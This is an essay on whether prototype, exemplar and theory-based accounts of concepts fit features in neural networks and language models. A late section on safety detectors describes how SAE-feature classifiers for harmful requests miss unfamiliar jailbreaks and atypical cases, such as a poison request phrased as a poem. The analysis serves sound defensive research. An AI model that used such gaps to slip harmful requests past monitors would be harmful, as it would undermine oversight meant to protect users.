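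The decomposition rewrites a table as a sum of simpler tables, which I'll call dimensions. If $o_{im}$ is 1 when object $i$ has attribute $m$ and 0 when it doesn't, then

$$o_{im} = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, v_i^\alpha\, u_m^\alpha$$

For each dimension $\alpha$, every object has a loading $v_i^\alpha$, every attribute has a weight $u_m^\alpha$, and the singular value $s_\alpha$ measures how much of the table the dimension accounts for. The squared loadings add up to 1, and so do the squared weights.

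The table below has two birds and two fish. Penguins swim, as fish do, and lungfish breathe air, as birds do. The table's singular values are 2.62, 1.62, 0.62 and 0.38. The loadings on the strongest dimension are all positive, so it represents what the four animals have in common. The second strongest dimension separates birds from fish, and the last column and bottom row give its loadings and weights.

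| Object | Feathers | Breathes air | Fins | Swims | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Penguin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Trout | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.60 |
| Lungfish | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.37 |
| Weight | 0.60 | 0.37 | −0.60 | −0.37 | |

Saxe and colleagues define an object's typicality as its loading, so the robin is a more typical bird than the penguin and the trout a more typical fish than the lungfish. To get the loading, we add up the weights of the object's attributes and divide by the singular value:

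$$v_i = \frac{1}{s}\sum_m u_m\, o_{im}$$

For the robin this is $(0.60 + 0.37)/1.62 = 0.60$. The penguin also swims, which takes away 0.37, so its loading is $0.60/1.62 = 0.37$. (The published formula also divides by the number of training examples, because it starts from averages rather than from the table itself.)

The prototype comes from the same calculation in the other direction. Each attribute's weight is the sum of the loadings of the objects that have it, again divided by the singular value:

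$$u_m = \frac{1}{s}\sum_i v_i\, o_{im}$$

Robins, penguins and lungfish breathe air, so the weight of that attribute is $(0.60 + 0.37 - 0.37)/1.62 = 0.37$. Typicality and the prototype therefore depend on each other. This would be circular as a definition, but the decomposition finds both at once, and nobody has to say beforehand which animals are birds.

This prototype differs from the standard one, which averages only a category's own members. The average of two members is equally far from both, so the standard prototype can't rank the robin or the penguin above the other. The robin ranks higher here only because the penguin shares an attribute with fish. This fits another finding from Rosch and Mervis's 1975 paper, that typical members of a category tend to share fewer attributes with members of other categories.

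The number of hidden units determines how much a linear network retains about individual animals. With four, the network can reproduce the whole table, including that penguins swim and robins don't. With only two, it learns the two strongest dimensions and approximates the rest. Its output for *swims* is then 0.72 for the penguin instead of 1, and 0.22 for the robin instead of 0. Although both networks learned from the same data in the same way, the smaller one makes the two birds more alike, as a summary would, while the larger one preserves their differences, as stored instances would.

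### How the dimensions develop during training

A network with two tables of weights learns the strongest dimensions first. The time it needs for each is roughly proportional to $1/s$, so the bird–fish dimension takes about 1.6 times as long as the one for what all four animals share. A network with a single table learns every dimension at about the same time. Saxe and colleagues use the two-table network's order of learning to explain why children learn broad distinctions before narrow ones.

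The order of learning also produces temporary mistakes. The network's output for a trout having feathers starts near zero, rises to 0.36 after the network learns the first dimension, falls to −0.22 after the second, and reaches the correct value of 0 after the last two. So training makes the network worse on this question for a while. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors with children's belief that worms have bones, which no one could have taught them directly.

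They also derive a condition for learning a category at all. Suppose a category consists of $K_o$ objects that tend to have $K_f$ attributes, in a world of $N_o$ objects and $N_f$ attributes. If each of these attributes occurs with probability $p$ inside the category and $q$ everywhere else, the category's coherence is

$$C = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \cdot \frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}}$$

In their simplified setting, the network can learn a category only if its coherence $C$ is greater than 1. With $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.2$, the first fraction is 1. In a world of 1,000 objects and 1,600 attributes, a category of 40 objects with 40 shared attributes has a coherence of 1.26. With 30 objects and the same number of shared attributes, the coherence is 0.95, so the network can't learn the category. This makes precise, without referring to causes, the idea that otters form a more coherent category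 than the things near the Eiffel Tower.

### Limits of the linear model

Adding layers to a linear network changes how it learns but not what it can compute, because multiplying by two matrices is equivalent to multiplying by one. If its inputs were attributes, each output would be a weighted sum of them, so the network couldn't reproduce the ratings of Rehder's students, who rated an animal with all or none of the causally linked attributes above one with only some.

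The account of typicality is also limited, because a fully trained network with enough hidden units does better on typical items only if the task depends on the bird–fish dimension alone. That dimension contributes 0.59 to the output for a robin having feathers and 0.36 for a penguin, so Saxe and colleagues argue that performance will be better for typical items. But the other dimensions make up the difference, and the network's full output is 1 for both birds.

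For a simple hierarchy, the model always favours the broadest categories, while people are quickest to name things at an intermediate level ("bird" rather than "animal" or "robin"). The model can favour the intermediate level only if the categories there are very different from one another. The researchers also decided for themselves what counts as an attribute, so they had already made much of the choice that Murphy and Medin said similarity can't explain.

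### Churchland's prototype vectors

Neither model represents causes, but the philosopher Paul Churchland argued in 1989 that a network's prototypes can serve as explanations. One of his examples was a network that distinguished sonar echoes of mines from those of rocks. After training, the two kinds of echo produced patterns in different regions of the hidden layer's activation space, with a typical pattern near the middle of each region. Churchland called such a pattern a prototype vector and claimed that explanatory understanding consists in activating the right one. On this account, when someone glimpses part of an animal and understands that it is a cat, they activate a pattern that contains far more information about cats than the glimpse provided.

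He mainly argued against the view that to explain something is to deduce it from laws. People often understand what is happening in a fraction of a second, and they usually can't state any laws. He proposed that causal explanations use prototypes of typical sequences of events, such as food cooking after someone heats it. On his account, a person's overall theory of the world is the whole set of connection strengths in the brain, so prototypes and theories describe the same network at different scales.

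One objection to Churchland's account is that recognising something is easier than understanding it. A person can learn to recognise a rash reliably without knowing what causes it. Churchland could say that the person's prototype is a poor one because it doesn't include the cause. But then understanding depends on the information in the prototype and how the person can use it, and activating a vector is not enough. A prototype of a sequence also doesn't show which steps caused which. By Churchland's standard, activating the pre-eclampsia features in Claude 3.5 Haiku might already count as understanding a patient's symptoms, even though no one has tested whether the links between those features represent causes.

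Fodor and Lepore raised a different objection. If a prototype is a point in a space, two people can share one only if their spaces have the same dimensions, and no two brains have matching sets of neurons. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered this in 2000 by comparing the distances between points instead of their positions. They trained networks to name colours, using several ways of encoding the input and several sizes of hidden layer. Colours that were close together in one network were usually close together in the others, so networks can have similar concepts without matching units. But this shows only that the networks sort the colours alike, and Fodor and Lepore could reply that two networks can have similar concepts without sharing any.

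### Buckner on abstraction in image networks

Churchland's networks were small, and he said little about how they got from raw input to a prototype. Cameron Buckner took up that question in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), a paper on deep convolutional networks, then the standard networks for recognising images. He started from an old puzzle about abstract ideas. John Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once", and George Berkeley replied that he could form no such idea.

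Buckner argues that a convolutional network reaches a general representation by repeatedly transforming particular images. Some steps detect a pattern, such as an edge, at each position in the image. Others, called pooling, combine the responses from nearby positions, often by keeping only the largest. If an edge detector's responses at three neighbouring positions are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, this kind of pooling gives 0.9. If the edge moves one place to the left, the responses might be 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and pooling still gives 0.9. After many such steps, the network's state depends much less on position, angle and lighting, and images of chairs that had little in common as pixels produce similar states.

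Buckner thinks this helps to reconcile prototypes with exemplars. A particular chair is a point in the transformed space, the category is a region, and a prototype is a point near the region's centre. The same transformations make it possible to average chairs meaningfully and compare a new chair with a remembered one. Researchers can run similar transformations in reverse to generate an image of a particular chair from a point in the region, which would explain how a general idea can bring specific instances to mind.

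Buckner partly reconciles the two theories. Both need a space in which similar things are close together, and he explains how such a space could arise. He doesn't settle whether a network classifies a new chair by its distance from the centre of the category, by its distance from many stored points, or by which side of a boundary it falls on.

It is also doubtful that these networks abstract the way people do. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues published tests using images that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, and ResNet-50, a standard image network, chose it 22% of the time. Retraining the network on images with altered textures raised its figure to about 81%, so the preference for texture came largely from the training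 data. Still, a network can recognise ordinary photographs very well even if its category for elephants is closer to *elephant skin* than to *elephant*. Changes too small for people to see can also make such a network misclassify an image, which would be surprising if it had kept only what makes a chair a chair.

### From small networks to features in language models

Language models learn from text rather than from a table of animals and attributes, but text implicitly contains something like a table, with words as rows and the contexts they occur in as columns. In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that a common version of Word2Vec implicitly factorises a table like this, in which each cell measures how much more often a word and a context occur together than chance would predict. So Word2Vec is closer to Saxe's mathematics than a modern language model is. This might partly explain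 why it matched human typicality ratings better than most decoder models did, though that comparison didn't use loadings.

The mathematics supports treating directions as the unit of analysis. It determines the patterns in the hidden layer only up to a rotation, so the bird–fish dimension need not match any one unit, and a researcher would have to find its direction. Representing the whole dimension would take at least two SAE features, because loadings can be negative and activation strengths can't. A bird feature might have strengths of 0.60 for the robin, 0.37 for the penguin and 0 for both fish, while a fish feature would have positive strengths for the fish and 0 for the birds. The bird feature would then be 0 for both a trout and a rose, even though the trout's loading is negative and the rose, which is neither a bird nor a fish, would have a loading near zero.

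Superposition is a bigger obstacle. A linear network can't learn more dimensions than it has hidden units, and the dimensions of a singular value decomposition are all at right angles. An SAE usually learns many more directions than the model's state has dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles, and its training favours directions that are rarely active. There is no reason to expect the two methods to find the same directions. If a bird feature does rank robins above penguins, the linear theory is only a possible explanation.

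Buckner's mechanism applies only partly to transformers. Like convolutional networks, they alternate weighted sums with nonlinear steps, and different descriptions of the same bridge can activate the same feature. But Buckner uses pooling to explain how convolutional networks come to ignore unimportant differences. Standard language models don't pool over neighbouring positions, so they would need a different explanation.

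Text makes up for one weakness of the small networks, because it contains people's explanations and reports of what happened when someone intervened. In 2023 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained agents only to imitate an expert's experiments on simple causal systems. The agents could then experiment on new systems, including ones with causal structures that were absent from their training, and use the results to reach a goal. A network that learns only by prediction can therefore gain some ability to discover causes. The study tested behaviour, so it doesn't show whether any one feature carries causal knowledge.

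The claim that a network stores no separate instances fits language models less well than it fits the small networks, because language models can reproduce some training passages word for word. A large model may use shared structure to represent most of its information about birds, but store something closer to a record of a passage that appeared many times in its training data.

Researchers could test whether the linear theory describes real features. They could build a table of the attributes that people list for birds, fish and other animals, decompose it, and find the dimension that best separates birds from the rest. They could then compare each bird's loading on that dimension with how strongly a bird feature activates for that bird in a neutral sentence, and with the bird's similarity to the plain average of birds. Birds that share many attributes with other animals, such as penguins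 and ostriches, would be the most informative, because the loading penalizes those shared attributes and similarity to the average doesn't. No test of this kind seems to have been published.

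## Whether one theory must be chosen, and what depends on it

Asking which of the three theories describes network features makes most sense if a single one of them describes people's concepts, which many psychologists and philosophers doubt. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers gradually accepted that people use prototypes, exemplars and theories, sometimes for the same subject on different occasions. They still disagree about whether this means there is one kind of concept, several kinds or none, and each answer suggests a different way to look for concepts in a network.

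### Machery's case against the word "concept"

The most radical answer comes from the philosopher Edouard Machery, who argued in a 2009 book that cognitive scientists should probably stop using the word "concept". As Machery explains in *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In psychology, a concept of something is a body of knowledge about it that a person keeps in long-term memory and uses by default to categorise, reason and understand language.
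2. For many categories, people have at least three such bodies of knowledge: a prototype, a set of exemplars and a theory.
3. These contain different types of information, people often use them in different processes, and they have little else of scientific interest in common.
4. A natural kind is a class whose members share many scientifically important properties because of some causal mechanism, as samples of water do because they consist of the same molecules.
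5. So concepts are not a natural kind.
6. Scientists should drop a term that doesn't pick out a natural kind, unless the benefits of keeping it clearly outweigh the costs.
7. The benefits of keeping "concept" don't, so psychologists should talk about prototypes, exemplars and theories instead.

Few people would deny that someone can know what dogs are usually like, remember particular dogs and understand why dogs bark, but Machery also thinks each body of knowledge is a separate concept, which the person can use to classify a dog or draw a conclusion about it. Some of his evidence comes from a study of tree experts, such as landscapers and park maintenance staff. When they judged whether something true of some trees would be true of others, they often reasoned about possible causes rather than about how typical the trees were. In other experiments, similarity explains people's judgements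 better.

Machery offers two tests for whether two pieces of knowledge belong to separate concepts. They do if using one doesn't make the other easier to retrieve, or if they lead to conflicting judgements and the person lets neither judgement overrule the other. For example, someone may believe that grandmothers have grey hair and that a grandmother is a parent's mother. These beliefs lead to conflicting judgements about a grandmother who looks young. If the person lets the judgement based on the second belief overrule the other, both beliefs can belong to one concept.

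Machery and Seppälä found that many people accepted both "In a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "In a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit". Depending on the pair of sentences tested, between 20% and 80% of participants accepted both. Machery suggests that people use a theory of tomatoes for one sentence and a prototype for the other. However, "in a sense" prompts people to look for two meanings, and "fruit" has both a botanical and a culinary one, so the answers could come from the ambiguity of "fruit" rather than from two concepts of a tomato.

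Virtel, in *A Response to Machery's Response*, objects that Machery has too little evidence that people use prototypes and exemplars in distinct processes. Such evidence would be hard to get, since the two models can make very similar predictions. But even if prototypes and exemplars were one kind, theories could still be another, so the objection doesn't show that concepts are a single kind.

### Pluralism, hybrids and the role of context

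The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf agrees that concepts come in several kinds but wants to keep the word "concept". On his pluralist theory (Weiskopf 2009), the context determines which kind a person uses. In *The theoretical indispensability of concepts*, a commentary on Machery's summary, he argues that concepts are a functional kind, united by what they do. Mousetraps are also a functional kind, since a spring trap and a glue trap may have little in common except that both catch mice.

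Weiskopf also argues that psychologists need the word "concept" to distinguish between two sorts of prototype. Vision may use prototypes too, such as a stored average of how faces look, but these don't combine freely the way concepts do. A person can combine the concept of a bird with other concepts, even to think about a bird that owes money. Machery could reply that psychologists can just say which prototypes combine freely and which don't. The disagreement is then partly about vocabulary, though the difference in how freely prototypes combine is real, and psychologists would have to describe it whatever words they used.

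According to hybrid theories, which the encyclopedia calls the more common view, a person has one concept of dogs, with a prototype, exemplars and a theory as its parts. The parts can contain different information and work through different processes, as long as they are connected and the person can resolve conflicts between them.

In *Are concepts a natural kind?*, Löhr (2023) defends a hybrid view by rejecting Machery's premise that concepts are, by definition, knowledge that people use by default. Typicality judgements change with context. People consider cows and goats typical after reading that Stacy volunteered to milk the animal, but horses and mules after reading that Fran wanted to ride it. Löhr notes that by 1999 even Rosch thought people create prototypes anew in each situation.

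Machery thinks people can retrieve default knowledge first and then adapt it. He points out that the same person's typicality judgements on two occasions correlate at about .8. (Judgements by two different people correlate at only about .5. Rosch's figure of .97 was higher because she compared group averages, in which individual differences mostly cancel out.) He also cites an experiment in which people took about as long to confirm that skunks stink after reading about a skunk under a willow as after reading about one stinking up the neighbourhood. But they took longer to confirm that a roof can be walked on after reading about a renovated roof than after reading about one that creaked under a repairman. Some knowledge therefore seems to come to mind in every context, and some only when it is relevant.

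Löhr also argues that typicality effects depend on which information becomes available at the right moment, not on its type. Someone who wrongly believed that apples are never yellow could still recognise most apples quickly. He proposes that the pieces of a concept belong together because they are connected in memory, so a person who thinks carefully can reconcile them. For example, she can work out that tomatoes are botanically fruit even though shops put them with the vegetables. But she has no reason to merge her beliefs about gold with those about water.

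This defence is modest, since Löhr claims only that Machery hasn't ruled out that concepts are a natural kind. It also makes it harder to say where a concept ends, because careful thought can connect almost anything a person knows about dogs with almost anything else she knows about animals. This brings back a version of the holism objection.

### Separate stores or one hybrid in a network

Machery's argument about "concept" also applies to "feature". SAEs find features for birds, bridges and the last digits of years, and these may have little in common beyond the method that extracted them. If so, we have no reason to expect one theory to fit them all.

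A pluralist might apply each theory to a different part of a language model, treating features as prototypes, attention to examples in the prompt as the use of exemplars, and links between features as theories. One problem is that Machery places concepts in long-term memory, which in a network is the weights. Examples in a prompt are more like what a person keeps in mind during a task. Another problem is that these parts don't work separately, since attention operates on the same internal states that features describe, and links between features at different words depend on attention.

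Pluralists would need evidence that a model can lose one way of classifying and keep another. For example, researchers could suppress a model's bird feature and check whether it still classifies made-up birds from labelled examples in the prompt. If it can still do this but no longer recognises robins without examples, the two abilities are at least partly separate. If both fail, the model probably uses the same feature for both.

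Conflicts between sources of information could also help. Machery expects people to be slower and less consistent when their prototypes, exemplars and theories conflict. Speed is a poor measure for most language models, which do the same amount of computation for each token, unless the model reasons in text. Researchers can still measure consistency. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues gave models examples with reversed labels, such as "negative" for a positive review. Small models mostly kept to what they had learned in training, while large ones more often followed the examples. This shows that the two sources can compete, but not that the model processes them in different ways.

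Researchers would have evidence for a hybrid if using one part made the others available and the model resolved conflicts between them consistently. The pre-eclampsia circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku gives some evidence that the parts are connected, since a few findings were enough to activate features for the disease's other signs. To test how a model resolves conflicts, researchers could ask it about a skunk that surgeons make look like a cat. If its quick answers vary with the wording, but its step-by-step reasoning always concludes that the animal is still a skunk, the model meets something like Löhr's condition. However, a model that reasons in text can write down one piece of information and reread it later, so it could combine two stores that have no internal connection.

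The dispute about default knowledge affects the typicality studies too. Shani and colleagues and Bolik and colleagues both put words into neutral sentences such as "This is a robin." If a model has default knowledge of robins, a neutral sentence is a sensible place to look for it. If typicality depends on context, their results may apply only to sentences of that kind. Researchers could use Machery's skunk example to find out, by checking whether a feature for bad smells is active at "skunk" in a sentence about a willow, or only when the sentence is about the smell.

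### Otsuka's comparison with machine learning

We can also compare the mathematics of these theories with that of networks. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, groups theories of concepts into four approaches and matches them with machine learning methods.

| Approach | Related theory | Mathematical structure | Example in machine learning |
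|---|---|---|---|
| Abstractionist | Definitional theory | Lattice, a kind of hierarchy | Expert systems |
| Similarity | Prototype and exemplar theories | Space with a measure of distance | Word2Vec |
| Functional | Some aspects of theory-theory | Manifold | Variational autoencoders |
| Invariance | Barsalou's later view that concepts simulate their instances | Group of transformations | Convolutional networks |

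A single SAE feature fits most naturally under similarity in Otsuka's scheme. He puts prototypes and exemplars in the same row, so we can't use the scheme to decide which of them a feature resembles.

In the functional approach, a concept is a constraint on which attributes can occur together. An animal's way of breathing, for example, has to suit how it moves. Variational autoencoders are networks that learn to compress and generate data. They can turn an image of one face smoothly into another, which suggests that they have learned some of these constraints. But a network can learn which attributes occur together without learning what causes what, so the functional approach captures less than theory-theory requires.

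The invariance approach describes what stays the same when something changes. If a face turns to the left, a good representation should show both that it is the same face and that it has turned. The blocks of directions that Fel and colleagues found come close to this, since a block's strength can stay the same while the position within it changes.

Otsuka replies to Machery that different theories can be mathematically related even if they describe different things in the mind. For example, some language researchers represent words as boxes in a space instead of points. The box for "dog" can lie inside the box for "animal", which gives a hierarchy, while the distances between boxes show similarity, so one structure can do what two rival theories describe. This shows that a network could combine the theories, but it doesn't show that language models do. Otsuka is agnostic about whether human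 brains resemble neural networks, and says that his comparison doesn't fully address attention.

### Weak activations and where to look for a concept

Suppose a bird feature activates at 5 for a robin, 2.2 for a penguin and 2 for a paper plane. A researcher who treats weak activations as error might set everything below 3 to zero, which would remove both the paper plane and the penguin. If the feature is a prototype, this cutoff discards an atypical bird. If it works by exemplars, the penguin's low score might only mean that the training data contained few birds like it. On theory-theory, neither low score means much until we know what the model infers from the activation.

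Researchers could therefore zero the feature in a passage about the penguin and see whether the model becomes less likely to infer that the animal lays eggs. If it does, the weak activation helps the model treat the penguin as a bird, and removing it would be a mistake. They would also have to check that a separate penguin feature doesn't support the same inference.

The choice of theory also affects where researchers look. If a hospital wanted to know whether a model has the concept of pre-eclampsia, a researcher who expects a prototype in one feature would check whether that feature is active for descriptions of the disease. One who expects the concept to occupy a region of the model's internal states would check whether unusual cases, such as pre-eclampsia that begins after the birth, produce states near those for ordinary cases. A theory-theorist would check how the model links the disease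 to other concepts, for example by testing whether its answers distinguish lowering the patient's blood pressure from curing the disease. A model could pass the single-feature check and still give dangerous advice about treatment.

Even a region in one layer may be too small to contain a whole concept. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers kept some layers of a trained network fixed and retrained the rest. Fixing only some of a series of neighbouring middle layers worked worse than fixing all of them, which suggests those layers depend on one another. An SAE trained on only one of them could miss part of the concept.

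### Detectors and atypical cases

Developers can use a feature as a detector, for instance by flagging a request as harmful when the feature's strength exceeds a threshold. If strength follows typicality, a fixed threshold will miss atypical cases first, and an ordinary accuracy test may not reveal this. Suppose a test set has 95 typical harmful requests and 5 atypical ones. A detector that catches all the typical requests and none of the atypical ones finds 95% of the harmful requests in the test. If users later send equal numbers of both kinds, it will find only 50%.

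In 2025 Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested detectors for harmful requests on unfamiliar jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples well. A combination of about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the model's internal state, was nearly perfect on both. The same year, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on 113 datasets and also found no consistent advantage for SAE features, including when the test data differed from the training data.

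A linear probe also compares a weighted sum with a fixed threshold, so the threshold alone can't explain why the SAE detectors failed. The SAE features probably left out information shared by familiar and unfamiliar requests. In Anthropic's tests, the tourist attraction feature missed Angkor Wat, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to atypical cases.

An unfamiliar jailbreak may hide a typical harmful request in unusual wording, so the request itself need not be atypical. Image classifiers have a similar problem with ordinary objects. In 2019 Andrei Barbu and colleagues collected photographs of household objects from odd angles and in unexpected places, and leading classifiers of the time scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on them than on a standard test. No one seems to have tested whether a feature-based detector's misses correlate with human typicality ratings.

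If a detector for dangerous requests misses unusual cases, the theories suggest different remedies. Under the prototype theory, developers could lower the detector's threshold and accept more false alarms. Under the exemplar theory, they could add features for unusual cases and flag a request if any one of them is active. Theory-theory suggests a detector for what an answer would allow someone to do. For example, a request for poison written as a poem resembles other poems, but answering it would be as dangerous as answering a plain request.

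### Whether having a feature means having a concept

Räz proposes a deliberately undemanding criterion for when a network has a concept. The network's patterns of activation must pick out the things the concept applies to, and the network must represent some of the inferences that make up the concept's meaning, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. It does not need to be conscious or have mental states. His examples include an image network that seemed to learn the concept of an aeroplane while learning to classify scenes such as airfields and hangars.

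Even this criterion is hard to apply, because researchers usually identify what a unit detects from a limited set of examples. Räz points out that a unit that seems to detect aeroplanes might really detect shiny tubes with horizontal bars. He suggests combining several methods and using artificial data. In this case, researchers could show the network shiny tubes without wings and aeroplanes with a dull finish.

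A bird feature that was active for penguins as well as robins could satisfy the first half of the criterion, but it couldn't satisfy the second half on its own, because the inferences depend on how the feature affects the rest of the network. So even on Räz's lenient account, the network has the concept and the feature is at most part of it.

Some philosophers require more of a concept. According to Gareth Evans's 1982 generality constraint, someone who can think that birds fly and that fish swim must also be able to think that fish fly. Weiskopf similarly expects concepts to combine freely and to work independently of what a person currently perceives. An image network with an aeroplane detector would probably fail these tests, since the detector may do nothing but help classify scenes.

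Language models seem to do better, because they can write sensibly about flying fish and birds in debt. But the same features may not be active each time, since many of a noun's features became inactive when Bolik and colleagues added adjectives to it. A model might combine concepts well even if its features don't. Anyone who says that a model "has the concept" of something should therefore say whether they mean that it can recognise instances, draw inferences about them or combine the concept with others.

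### Theories of people, not of network parts

We may also be wrong to expect any of the theories to fit a feature. Psychologists developed them to explain how people categorise and reason. They describe what information people use, usually without specifying how the brain stores it. A psychologist who believes in prototypes doesn't have to believe that any single neuron is one. Similarly, a language model could rate robins as more typical birds than penguins and still classify an altered skunk as a skunk, even if none of its parts corresponded to a prototype or a theory.

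A network's parts can match what one of these theories describes if someone designs the network that way. In 1992 the psychologist John Kruschke published a model of human category learning in which each hidden unit represented a stored exemplar. But no one designs language models like this, so any match would have to come from training. A model's success at categorising is not evidence that training produced one.

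The theories are still useful on this view, because they make different predictions about a whole model's behaviour, such as how its judgements of other birds would change if it had never read about seabirds. Researchers could also measure how a single feature responds to penguins, exaggerated birds and altered skunks without deciding whether to call the feature a prototype. A developer could use those measurements directly to set a threshold.
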